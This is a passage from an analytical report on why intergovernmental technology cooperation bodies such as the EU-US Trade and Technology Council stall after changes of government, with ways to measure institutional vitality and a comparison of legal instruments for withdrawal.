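# Why intergovernmental technology cooperation bodies stall after changes of government

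## Background: the bodies, and how to tell that one has stalled

A technology cooperation body is a standing arrangement through which governments work together on technology, such as a council, a partnership or a series of summits, whether or not a treaty backs it. These bodies deal with technical standards, export controls, data rules and, in recent years, the testing of AI systems. After a change of government (a new head of government or governing party taking office in a member country), some go quiet and others carry on, occasionally under another name. Explaining the difference requires a way to tell a body that has stopped from one that never did much.

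### Four bodies

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council is a bilateral body that EU and US leaders agreed to establish at their Brussels summit on 15 June 2021, according to the European Council's *EU-US summit, Brussels, 15/06/2021* (2021). Three US cabinet members and two executive vice presidents of the European Commission co-chaired its first meeting, in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021. The White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021) sets out tasks for ten working groups, on subjects ranging from technology standards, including AI, to investment screening and small firms' access to digital tools. The two sides also stated that their cooperation was "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of either, so each kept its power to make its own rules.

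The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence is a minilateral body, meaning that a small, chosen group of governments runs it. Fifteen founding members launched it on 15 June 2020. The UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists them as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Experts from government, industry, universities and civil society were to do the work in four groups, with support from a secretariat in Paris and centres in Montréal and Paris.

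The AI summits have no fixed membership. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. The UK government (2023) announced the declaration and said that the next hosts had confirmed. A summit in Seoul followed in May 2024.

The last body is a network of national agencies. An AI safety institute is a government office that tests AI systems and studies their risks. It is an example of a counterpart agency, meaning a national office that does a member's share of a joint body's work. Institutes and similar offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 and described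 themselves as technical organisations.

The United States took part in all four from the first day.

### Why governments skip the treaty

None of the four is based on a treaty, unlike the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation that studies and coordinates economic policy. Article 14 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* required each signatory to ratify or accept the convention in line with its own constitution. Twenty countries signed on 14 December 1960, but ratification took some of them months. According to the OECD's list of dates, Canada deposited its ratification on 10 April 1961 and Austria on 29 September.

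Governments found an informal body with a political statement instead, and usually give it no permanent staff. The Global Partnership had no treaty but did have a secretariat, which the OECD agreed to host. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011) explains the choice by what governments need at the time. Informal bodies suit governments that want to move fast, change course easily, leave some terms vague or avoid strict enforcement. They also suit governments that do not yet know what their partners want, because they lose little if a meeting without legal commitments goes nowhere. A joint statement also needs no ratification vote, whereas a US president who wants the Senate's consent to a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present.

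Freedom of action seems to matter most where the stakes are high. In a later study of 149 informal bodies, *Cooperation under Autonomy*, Vabulas and Snidal (2020) found that 32% dealt mainly with security, compared with 4% of treaty organisations. One of them is the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Its members decide case by case whether to join an exercise, yet membership has grown sevenfold. Informality alone is therefore a poor predictor of failure, but it does mean that a new government that loses interest has very little to undo.

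### Measuring whether a body is alive

A body has stalled when it stops meeting or stops producing anything, but has not been formally ended. Nobody announces a stall, so it has to be dated from the body's record. A body's vitality, meaning how active it is, can be judged by its meetings and output.

*Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) was the first systematic attempt to measure stalling. Gray began with a standard list of international organisations that have more than two members, regular meetings and a secretariat, and kept those that try to create a free-trade area among their members. That left seventy organisations from 1948 to 2013, counting renamed versions separately. Gray then coded each organisation year by year on two indicators.

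Gray took one indicator, activity, from the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, which tracks whether organisations are active and when they meet. The other indicator was trade. Economists use a "gravity model" to predict how much two countries should trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them and features such as a common language or border. Gray subtracted this prediction from the actual trade among an organisation's members. A result below zero suggests that something, possibly political, still hinders trade.

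An organisation counted as dead in any year when the *Yearbook* omitted it or marked it inactive, however much its members traded. It counted as a "zombie" if it was still active but its members traded less than predicted. To count as alive, it had to meet at least once that year, and its members had to trade at least as much as predicted. By this coding, about 52% were alive, nearly 38% were zombies and about 10% were dead.

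These are shares of organisation-years, so a single body can count towards all three. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organisation, went from zombie in 1994 to alive in 2013 after its members began to meet in full again. The 38% is therefore not the share of organisations that turn into zombies and stay that way.

The test can be too lenient, since one meeting a year is easy to manage and countries may trade heavily for reasons unrelated to their joint organisation. It can also be too harsh. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade but turned to security in 1990 and built a well-regarded peacekeeping force. Gray controls for this problem in additional tests, and the coding agrees well with three other measures of how such organisations perform (a reliability score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect).

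For technology bodies the larger difficulty is that no gravity model exists. Nothing predicts how many joint standards or test reports two governments ought to produce in a year. The obvious substitute is the body's own past, and Gray's later work takes that route. In Gray's *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020) the three categories had already become four, and Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, turned them into a procedure. The states are now life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. The analyst picks indicators that fit the body, normally meetings and activities (Gray's word for outputs such as decisions, reports and monitoring), and asks whether each has fallen, held steady or risen against the body's own recent record. The two answers together point to a state:

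| | Meetings down | Meetings stable | Meetings up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs down | Decline | Stagnation | Stagnation or transition |
| Outputs stable | Stagnation | Life | Stagnation or transition |
| Outputs up | Change | Change | Life (growth) |

The right-hand column is ambiguous because extra meetings without extra results may be empty routine or the negotiations that come before a reform, and which one it was only becomes clear in later years. Gray's example is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States set up in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. As the aid ran out in the 1950s, the members kept meeting but produced less and less, and their talks on a free-trade area failed. This counts as stagnation on the grid, but the meetings gave the members a place to renegotiate the organisation's purpose, and in 1961 it became the OECD.

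The states describe only how active a body is, so a busy body can still be useless. A dormant one can be worth keeping for its legal authority and institutional memory. Gray finally asks what is holding a weak body back, and distinguishes a lack of political will from a lack of staff or skill. More money does not help a body whose members will not authorise it to act.

### An invented record

Suppose two countries set up a technology council. At the end of year 4, one of them elects a new governing party, which takes office on the first day of year 5. The counts below are made up.

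| Year | Meetings | Joint outputs | Against years 1–3 | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 5 | baseline | |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | baseline | |
| 3 | 13 | 7 | baseline | |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | meetings stable, outputs down | Stagnation |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | both down | Decline |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | both down | Decline |

The baseline averages 13 meetings and 6 outputs a year. Gray sets no numerical threshold for "down", so here a count is down if it is lower than in any of the first three years. In year 4, the number of meetings is normal at 12, but outputs are down to 3. In year 5, the council produces nothing, which meets the definition of a stall. Year 5 alone would be weak evidence, though, because a new government may still be reviewing what it inherited. That explanation is much harder to sustain in year 6.

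If an analyst kept updating the baseline each year, a body with no meetings or outputs in years 6 and 7 would be rated "stable, stable" in year 7 and so classed as alive. Gray avoids this by treating a body that is flat at a low level as stagnant. When the question is about a change of government, it is simpler to fix the baseline before the change and leave it there.

Suppose instead that in year 5 the ministers meet only three times, but the two countries' laboratories publish nine joint test reports. Meetings are down and outputs are up, so the council's state is "change". A journalist who counted only ministerial meetings would have wrongly reported that the council had died. Counting meetings can also hide a decline. Twelve video calls between junior officials would keep the count steady while the council lost its political weight, so Gray advises looking at who attends as well as how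 often the council meets.

### Why a stall after an election proves little

In the invented record, the council stalled in the first year of a new government, but its outputs had already fallen from six to three, half of the total loss, before that government took office. Whatever caused the earlier fall (a finished work programme, a quarrel, a minister who had lost interest) might have stalled the council even without the election. Officials who expect a change of government may also hold work back or rush it out while they still can. Rushing would make a body look more active in the last year before the change than it really was.

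A second problem is that all four bodies described above were exposed to the same change of government at the same time. Each had the United States or one of its agencies as a member, and in January 2025 Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, which changed both the president and the governing party. If ten such bodies had stalled that year, they would be closer to one observation than to ten, because a single government's decisions could have caused all ten stalls.

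The most widely used dataset of international organisations, the Correlates of War list, includes only bodies with a treaty and a secretariat or something similar. Roger and Rowan (2020), in *Analyzing International Organizations*, estimate that this leaves out the informal organisations, roughly a third of all those operating. They list 217 informal bodies for 1815 to 2010, while Vabulas and Snidal list 149. The two teams define informal bodies differently, but the size of the gap suggests how uncertain the record is.

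Vabulas and Snidal report that only 19 of their 149 bodies, or 13%, died without a replacement. They warn that their sources favour bodies that leave a trail, which short-lived bodies are less likely to do. Their counting rules also lower the figure. Where the date of death is unclear, a body counts as dead only after ten years without activity, so one that last met in December 2024 would not count until December 2034. With a five-year threshold, the share rises to 18%. When governments rename an informal body or replace it with another, the dataset lists it under the latest name and records no death. The dataset also excludes bodies with two members and networks of technical officials. It would therefore leave out the Trade and Technology Council and the network of institutes, and probably the Global Partnership too, because it has a secretariat. Of the four, only the summits clearly fit.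 The low death rate is therefore useful evidence about informal bodies in general, but weak evidence about the kinds of body discussed here.

Two checks are practical with records like these, and the following chapters apply both wherever the evidence allows. The first compares the body's activity before and after the change of government. A body that met and published at its usual rate until the new government took office, and then stopped, is much better evidence that the change caused the stall than one that was already fading. The second compares bodies that faced the same change. If one stalled and another with the same members did not, the change of government cannot be the whole explanation, and some difference between the two bodies, or in what the new government wanted from them, must also have mattered.

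Gray takes the second approach to the Caribbean, where countries with similar markets, colonial histories and administrative limits produced both the West Indian Federation, which collapsed by 1962, and the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, which still thrives. The comparison is loose, since the second organisation dates from 1981 and never faced the federation's crisis. January 2025 allows a closer comparison, between bodies facing the same government on the same day. But it covers only one change of government in one country, and bodies with their own staff also tend to have other advantages, such as a budget and a permanent address. Separating the effect of staff from the effects of those advantages requires evidence from changes of government in other countries and earlier decades.

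## How a body goes quiet: the EU-US Trade and Technology Council

EU and US ministers met as the Trade and Technology Council six times between September 2021 and April 2024. The council has not met since, and neither side has formally ended it. Officials, journalists and think tanks followed it closely, so most stages of its stall have known dates.

### How it began

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), and Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, proposed the council to the incoming Biden administration in late 2020, according to Brattberg's *Adaptation or Atrophy?* (2024). Officials in the Commission's trade department had devised it to steady relations with the United States after Donald Trump's first term. Institut Montaigne's *Lessons from the TTC for Europe's Foreign Economic Policy* (2025), a policy paper that draws on interviews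 in Brussels with people involved in the council, adds that the designers meant it to work whoever won the 2020 election.

European officials had reason to want regular meetings. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, recalled in Table.Media's *Review of the EU-US TTC* (2024) that official contacts stopped during Trump's first term and that he had to meet an acquaintance from the US Commerce Department in secret. Institut Montaigne, however, dates a first strategic conversation, largely about China, to the end of that term. The council was created only after Biden took office, when US officials quickly endorsed the proposal and helped design the new body.

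The Commission hoped the Trade and Technology Council would make trade easier and provide a place to work out joint technical standards, while Biden's officials mainly wanted European policy on China to line up with their own. Brattberg reports occasional tension over this until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave both sides an urgent common task.

The US Trade Representative, the US secretaries of commerce and state, and the EU commissioners for trade and competition led the council and met about every six months. Ten working groups did the detailed work between meetings. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that US agencies and Commission departments chaired the groups together. The council had no staff of its own. Everyone in it held an ordinary government job and depended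 on a minister at home for time and instructions.

### What it produced

The council made its biggest difference on export controls. Around 2020, officials in Brussels described their cooperation with the United States as "grabbing coffee on the sidelines of a Wassenaar meeting", where a group of states agrees on lists of sensitive goods to control. US officials had been reluctant to deal with the EU on export controls because its member states hold the power to impose them. The council's working group on export controls addressed this by including national representatives, which no other group did, and member governments had to approve its decisions. The group shared information on licences, opened talks on enforcement and introduced new items to the Wassenaar list. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the group's officials already knew one another, and they coordinated restrictions on dual-use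 goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Institut Montaigne calls this the most valuable result from a European point of view.

On semiconductors, the two sides set up an early warning system for supply disruptions and a mechanism for telling each other about public subsidies. They activated the early warning system after China's 2023 restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. The Commission gained more from these exchanges than the US government did, because US law can compel companies to hand over supply chain data. "We've learned more from the United States than from our own companies," one European official told Institut Montaigne. In April 2024 the two sides renewed both mechanisms for three years, though the Congressional Research Service describes only an "aim to extend" them.

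The council also adopted a common standard for charging electric trucks and buses. It took the protocol from CharIN, an industry group that German carmakers started. Participants widely regard the standard as one of the council's best results.

The Council's work on AI consisted mostly of shared concepts. The two sides wrote a joint roadmap on managing AI risks and a common list of AI terms, which they updated in April 2024. They also drafted a voluntary code of conduct for AI, which Brattberg credits as the foundation for the Hiroshima process, the AI talks among the G7 group of large advanced economies. Belton and Gruenig (2025), in *The Future of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council*, found that the two sides announced results on technology at all six ministerial meetings but had no comparable record on trade.

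European officials also learned about screening foreign investment, though this result was less visible. The EU's rules had been in force for less than a year when the council first met. The Commission scheduled its coordination meetings with member states just before the working group's sessions with the Americans, so that each session put pressure on the member states to prepare. By May 2025 only Cyprus, Croatia and Greece still lacked a screening system, and all three were due to have one by the end of the year.

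### How it stopped

The Trade and Technology Council went quiet before any government changed. After the Leuven meeting of 4 and 5 April 2024, the Commission explained that both sides were entering election periods and would "reflect on the lessons learned so far" (Eunews, 2024). Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, had already called Leuven the "capstone" meeting. Brattberg, writing between the European elections in June and the US election in November, expected the working groups to do some follow-up and more ambitious agreements to wait.

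Ministers would normally have met again in late 2024 or early 2025, but they did not. The longest earlier gap had been the eight months between the fourth meeting, in Sweden in May 2023, and the fifth, in January 2024. When Trump took office on 20 January 2025, more than nine months had passed since the Leuven meeting. The pause was deliberate and reasonable, but it meant that the new US team had no meeting to cancel and could let the council lapse by doing nothing.

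Next, the council lost its co-chairs. All three US co-chairs left office with Biden. In Brussels, von der Leyen stayed on as president, but neither European co-chair kept the post that carried the role when her new Commission started work in December 2024. A body like this depends on sponsors, meaning leaders or ministers whose support keeps it on the political calendar. The council still had some in Brussels. Maroš Šefčovič, the new trade commissioner, had offered to "revamp" it before he took up the job, but no one in Washington accepted the offer.

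The new administration's early decisions also removed much of what the working groups had to discuss. On his first day Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety, and his officials opposed both climate regulation and new rules for technology companies. In March 2025 the Polish foreign policy institute PISM judged in *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* that the meetings would most likely end, but it did not expect an announcement. Ending the council officially would have required a formal step by one of the two sides. PISM expected Trump's officials to ignore the council instead, because it mattered little to him and the public knew little about it.

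On 25 March 2025 Šefčovič went to Washington with Björn Seibert, von der Leyen's head of cabinet and a central figure in EU-US cooperation on China. They reportedly brought an offer to remove tariffs on all industrial goods. According to Institut Montaigne, Mike Waltz, Trump's national security adviser, did not grant them a meeting. The visit shows how little access the Europeans had when someone would have had to propose a council meeting, though it was about trade in general and is not direct evidence that anyone turned one down. Because the council was bilateral, the Commission could not hold a meeting by itself, and inactivity on either side was enough to stall it.

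Without ministers, the working groups had nobody to report to and no deadlines. Officials could still call their counterparts but could no longer make commitments. Technical exchanges on export controls, for example, continued into the first months of the Trump administration, after the joint policy they served had ended. European officials had no clear idea whether the US government wanted more sanctions or even intended to keep the existing ones. When the EU adopted its sixteenth package of sanctions against Russia on 24 February 2025, the third anniversary of the invasion, the US government announced no new measures.

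In May 2025 Institut Montaigne described the council as "effectively defunct", although neither side had declared it over. The Europeans were already planning without it. Agence Europe's *To boost EU's technological competitiveness* noted that the Commission's June strategy for digital relations with the rest of the world did not directly address cooperation with the United States.

The clearest statement of the US position came almost a year later, second-hand, from Šefčovič. After several days of talks in Washington, he told Corlin and Tadeo (2026), in *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*, that the Americans had little interest in reviving the council. He said they did not seem to want a "formal structure" and preferred direct talks on specific issues.

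By December 2026, 32 months had passed since Leuven. The council's whole active life, from the first ministerial meeting to the last, took 30.

### Which results outlasted it

There appears to be no public confirmation from 2026 that any of the council's joint mechanisms is still running. This is weak evidence that they have stopped, since officials can exchange data on chip supplies for years without announcing it. A better way to judge whether each of the council's results is likely to have lasted is to look at what it needs in order to continue.

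| Result | What it needs | Latest public sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls on Russia | Each side's own law; political agreement for joint updates | Technical contacts in early 2025, but no new US measures alongside the EU's in February 2025 |
| Early warning on chip supplies | Officials who keep exchanging data | Renewed in April 2024 for three years; Institut Montaigne thought its future uncertain in May 2025 |
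| Exchange on chip subsidies | Two governments willing to report their subsidies | Same as above |
| Truck charging standard | Manufacturers that build to it | Adopted; an industry group developed the underlying protocol |
| AI roadmap and shared terms | Governments that want similar AI policies | Terms last updated in April 2024 |
| Investment screening | National laws in the EU | Last three member states due to have a system by the end of 2025 |

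The truck standard and the investment screening systems have the best prospects because neither needs another ministerial meeting. Companies that have built chargers to a specification have commercial reasons to stay with it, and a Greek screening law stays in force whatever the US government thinks of the council. The chip mechanisms are the weakest of the results that still exist on paper, because they consist entirely of the EU and the US sharing information. Their three-year term ends in spring 2027, and no council is left to renew them.

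In May 2025, Institut Montaigne recommended keeping the chip alert system, the exchange on charging standards and the cooperation on export controls even without the council, which suggests that its interviewees thought there was still something to keep. It also recommended that agencies deal directly with each other, for example the Commission's industry department with the US Commerce Department. Brattberg had made a similar point a year earlier, arguing that much of what the council had agreed "could easily be discarded" by less cooperative leaders, so officials had a reason to move the promising parts down to agencies or out to industry before the election.

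The US Congress had no formal role in approving the council's results. In November 2024, the Congressional Research Service suggested that members might consider whether this limited how durable and enforceable the results were. Because legislators had never voted on the council, they also had no political stake in defending it.

### Was it already failing?

A strong objection to this account is that Trump's officials only stopped attending a council that was no longer useful.

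The council's hardest test was the Inflation Reduction Act, which Biden signed in August 2022. The law offered large subsidies for clean energy and limited some tax credits to products with enough local content. Many Europeans considered this discriminatory and contrary to world trade rules. Although the dispute was about trade and technology, Biden and von der Leyen set up a separate task force to handle it. One European participant told Institut Montaigne that "the TTC never assumed the role it was meant to play" and called the Act the opposite of convergence with the EU.

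Talks on a joint arrangement for low-carbon steel and aluminium, which ran alongside the council, also stalled. The US wanted tariffs that varied with the carbon emitted in production, and criteria to shut out countries with excess capacity, such as China. The EU rejected this as discrimination under world trade rules. Negotiations on critical minerals, meant to give European companies access to some of the Act's tax credits, stalled in October 2023 over US inspections of mines and processing plants, and remained stalled after the Leuven meeting.

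Five days before Biden left office, his administration published new export rules for advanced AI chips and models. The rules put ten EU countries in a favoured group and set tighter limits for the other seventeen. The US government divided the EU's single market on its own, even though export controls were the council's strongest subject, AI was one of its main themes, and the two sides had spent more than three years learning to consult each other.

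The council handled such disputes badly partly because it was a forum for discussion and could not conclude binding agreements. Belton and Gruenig blame its broad agenda, which combined competing ambitions. Specialists from the Commission's climate and industry departments complained that their American counterparts were generalists, often from the State Department. On the European side, the Commission had few staff for the work, and several member states complained that it did not keep them informed.

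The timetable made these problems worse. Ministers met roughly every six months and wanted something to announce, but most of the hard questions, such as how to measure the carbon emitted in making a tonne of steel, take much longer to settle. The working groups were therefore under pressure to bring what they could finish in time, and Institut Montaigne's interviewees described some of the results as cosmetic. Companies saw little that affected them and few chances to contribute, and Brattberg found that many gradually lost interest. After the fourth meeting, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg published *U.S.-EU Collaboration on Trade Issues Has Yet to Yield Substantial Deliverables*.

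By 2024 the council had critics in both US parties. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank with ties to Trump, questioned whether it served any purpose. Some Democrats thought it inefficient, and PISM reports that observers expected a review of the council even if Kamala Harris won the presidency.

The council's record fits this story less well. By Gray's two indicators, meetings and outputs, it was alive until April 2024. Ministers met about twice a year. The Leuven meeting was among the more productive, with the chip renewals, the new list of AI terms, a common vision for 6G mobile networks and a joint catalogue of good practice in green public procurement. The only visible sign of trouble came after the fifth meeting, in January 2024, when each side published its own summary instead of a joint statement, but the two sides issued a joint statement again at Leuven.

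This record may make the council look slightly better than it was. Its last two meetings took place less than four months apart in an election year, as one would expect if officials were rushing to finish their work while they still could. Even if they were, they thought the work was worth finishing.

The council also had most of its weaknesses from the start. It already had ten working groups and no binding powers in February 2022, when it helped to organise export controls against Russia quickly. Since these weaknesses were present in the good years, they cannot by themselves explain why the meetings stopped, although they may have worn down the council's supporters over time. Brattberg, who was critical of the results, still expected a second Biden administration to keep the council in some form, with fewer working groups and fewer ministerial meetings. That forecast cannot be tested,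 but the forecasters who discussed a Democratic victory expected a review or a slimmer council, while those who discussed a Trump victory thought abandonment likely.

The EU's Trade and Technology Council with India, which also combines ministerial meetings with working groups, points the same way. The European Commission's *EU-India discuss progress in shared digital priorities* (2025) records that the council's digital working group met in Brussels on 31 October 2025 to prepare for a ministerial meeting in 2026, so the Commission was still using the format. The comparison is loose, since the EU's disputes with India differ from those with the United States, and a working group meeting is weaker evidence than a ministerial one would be.

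Most likely, the change of government explains why the council went quiet, and the council's weak record explains why this had so few consequences for the new administration. No US company could trace a loss to the missing meetings, and no member of Congress had a law to cite. The council would have been much harder to ignore if it had settled the steel dispute.

### Where the talks take place now

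After the council stopped meeting, EU-US talks on technology moved into trade negotiations. In July 2025 Trump and von der Leyen agreed a trade deal, the Turnberry agreement, that set US tariffs on most EU goods at 15%. It left out steel and aluminium, on which the US had charged 50% since June. The US government then made looser digital rules a condition for lowering the steel and aluminium tariffs. Its targets were the Digital Services Act, an EU law against illegal content online, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can use their dominance.

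The council had handled the same two laws differently. Its working group on data and platforms began badly because the American members saw the laws mainly as trade barriers. According to Institut Montaigne, they gradually accepted that the laws served aims they shared, such as protecting children online. The EU refused to negotiate the laws in the council, as it refuses now, but the group gave US officials a regular place to complain, and no tariffs depended on the EU's response.

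On 24 November 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met EU trade ministers in Brussels. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Lutnick meets with EU Leaders in Brussels* describes this as their first trip there since taking office. Eunews (2025) reported that they set out their conditions for lower steel tariffs to Šefčovič and to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Lutnick and Greer held two of the three US posts that had co-chaired the council, and Šefčovič held one of the two European ones. Nearly everyone needed for a ministerial meeting was in Brussels discussing the council's subjects, but they did not meet as the council. The US government was evidently willing to discuss technology, but no longer through a standing body with a shared agenda.

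In place of the council, the two sides have discussed a "digital dialogue". The Commission confirmed on 1 April 2026 that it was in talks to set one up, and added that EU legislation was "non-negotiable", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue to strengthen cooperation*. On the same day Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, was in Brussels criticising the EU's AI law and the Digital Markets Act. Officials told Crofts and Hirst (2026), in *EU says US tech talks will ‘clarify’ approach not meddle in enforcement*, that the dialogue would be a forum for explaining contentious policies and would have no part in enforcement cases, which gives it a narrower purpose than the council had.

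Progress on the dialogue was slow. In May 2026 *Adoption of EU-US Trade Deal and Launch of EU-US Digital Dialogue* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, was still calling on both sides to launch it. It also cited an "urgent need to start working" on an agreement to recognise each other's cybersecurity certification, which the two sides had promised under the Turnberry deal almost a year before. In June the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that EU officials had agreed Virkkunen should lead the talks, according to osna.fm's *EU Appoints Commissioner Virkkunen to Engage US in Digital Regulatory Dialogue*.

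In July the Commission fined Google nearly $1 billion. The same day, Greer said the EU was taking an increasingly aggressive approach to US technology companies (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). He said real dialogue could happen only "during a ceasefire" (MLex, *EU action against Google threatens transatlantic stability, US trade rep says*, 2026). Trump announced a formal investigation of the EU's trade practices (Corlin and Ruffino, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*, 2026). It is unclear whether the digital dialogue has ever held a regular session.

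Between the crises, contact depends on individual visits. Virkkunen's programme for one trip to the United States listed the heads of several technology companies and, in Washington, the chairs of the Federal Communications Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the House Judiciary Committee. Roberto Viola, the Commission's senior digital official, co-chaired the working group meeting with India in October 2025 but had no equivalent group with the United States. In June 2026 he argued that Europe's push for its own technology was not a break with America, but warned that US limits on access to the most advanced AI models could harden European attitudes (Dinzeo, 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*). Supply chains for chips and AI now have a separate forum in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative whose declaration the Commission signed that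 same month.

A revived council might not achieve much at present. Scott's *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (2026) attributes the deepest damage to Trump's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026, which had nothing to do with technology. Scott ran workshops on EU-US digital relations and found that the two sides still share many aims. Both want to protect children online and rein in Google's app store, and both need an agreement on how police can obtain electronic evidence held across the Atlantic. Scott nevertheless calls cooperation on these issues a non-starter for now, because neither side can risk admitting publicly how much they agree on. Virkkunen was more hopeful a few days later and played down the gap between the two sides' rules, according to Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules, says EU tech chief* (2026).

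Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and Echikson and Bologa (2026), in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?*, see potential new partners there for the EU on technology regulation. Congress cannot summon the co-chairs of the Trade and Technology Council, which was an executive project from the beginning, but it has its own channel in the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue, where members of the House meet members of the European Parliament. The executive's contacts with the EU remain occasional. When EU trade ministers reviewed relations with the United States on 30 November 2026, Greer joined them by video link for part of the afternoon, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026).

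## What it takes to leave: legal form and withdrawal

The US government dropped out of the Trade and Technology Council without sending a withdrawal letter. The council was based on a joint statement, which has no exit procedure. Most treaties have one, which raises the question of whether a treaty would have kept the council going.

### Five kinds of legal footing

Governments can found a technology cooperation body on five kinds of instrument, which differ in how much a later government must do to withdraw. Where the rules vary by country, the table gives the US rules.

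| Instrument | What a new government must do to stop | How long it takes | Who can object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint statement | Nothing | No time | Partner governments, informally |
| Memorandum of understanding | Nothing, or give the notice the text asks for | The notice period, which nobody can enforce | Partner agencies, informally |
| Executive agreement | Give formal notice | Depends on the exit clause, often about a year | Partner governments, under international law; Congress, if it authorised the agreement |
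| Ratified treaty | Give formal notice | As for an executive agreement | Partner governments, under international law; senators, though courts may not help them |
| Participation written into domestic law | Get the legislature to change the law | As long as legislation takes | Legislators and courts |

A joint statement records what officials agreed at a meeting, and a government that has lost interest in it can simply stop acting on it. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) collected more than 800 joint statements from the White House and the State Department. They often read like press releases, and few have articles or a termination clause. Some still matter for decades. The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the United States and China set out principles for their relations, prepared the way for full diplomatic ties seven years later.

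A memorandum of understanding looks like a treaty, often with numbered articles, but the parties do not intend it to create obligations under international law. The US government had no central collection of these documents, so Bradley and colleagues searched agency websites, filed 23 freedom-of-information requests and sued three departments. They collected more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements from 34 agencies. Of these, 57% provide for cooperation between regulators, 53% for exchanging information and 27% for future meetings or consultations. Technology cooperation bodies spend most of their time on these activities.

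About 65% of the agreements have a termination or withdrawal clause, including 84% of those that are expressly non-binding. In a non-binding agreement the clause has no legal force, so its purpose is probably to let partners part on agreed terms. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency said the agency mostly uses non-binding agreements because it often has no dedicated funding, and if the money goes, "we aren't bound to carry it out".

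Hardly anyone outside an agency can object when it lets a memorandum lapse. US agencies did not have to report non-binding agreements to Congress until September 2023, when a law passed in December 2022 took effect. The law covers only significant agreements and exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

An executive agreement is binding under international law, but a US president can conclude it without the Senate vote that a treaty needs. Despite the name, Congress has usually authorised such agreements beforehand in a general statute.

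The Paris climate agreement shows that a formal exit can be slow and that the delay may achieve little. President Obama joined it in 2016 without a Senate vote. Bradley and colleagues explain that his administration had insisted on a non-binding emissions target so that it could join without asking Congress. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement barred notice of withdrawal for its first three years and then required a one-year wait, so the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020. The United States remained a party for those 41 months, while Trump's officials dismantled domestic rules for cutting emissions.

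The US Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote to approve a treaty but does not specify how to withdraw from one. When President Carter ended the US defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had the authority to do so. Presidents have continued to withdraw from treaties on their own authority. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires twelve months' notice.

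Other countries give their legislatures more say over withdrawal. South Africa's government gave notice in 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. A court there ruled the notice invalid because parliament had not approved it, and the government revoked it.

Domestic law offers the strongest protection against withdrawal. In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that ministers could not give notice to leave the European Union without an Act of Parliament, because membership had become part of domestic law. The ruling forced the government to win a public vote in Parliament, which passed the Act within two months, and the United Kingdom left in January 2020. In December 2023 the US Congress similarly barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds Senate vote or an act of Congress. Lawyers disagree about whether Congress can bind a president in this way.

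None of the four bodies described in the first chapter began with this kind of protection. Even if one had, the law could have required a government to stay a member but could hardly have made its ministers contribute.

### How long binding agreements last

Binding agreements differ in how long they survive. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compared US treaties with executive agreements, using data on 7,966 agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's annual list. Only 5% of the agreements were treaties. About 20% of all the agreements ended during the period, after an average of 7.3 years.

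Averaging those lifetimes would be misleading, because the other 80% were still in force when the data stopped and nobody knows how long they will last. Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use for patients who outlive a trial, deals with this by estimating a hazard. Here that is the chance that an agreement still in force will end in the current year. In the version Nyarko used, the Cox model, the hazard of agreement *i* at age *t* is

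h_i(t) = h_0(t) × e^(x_i β)

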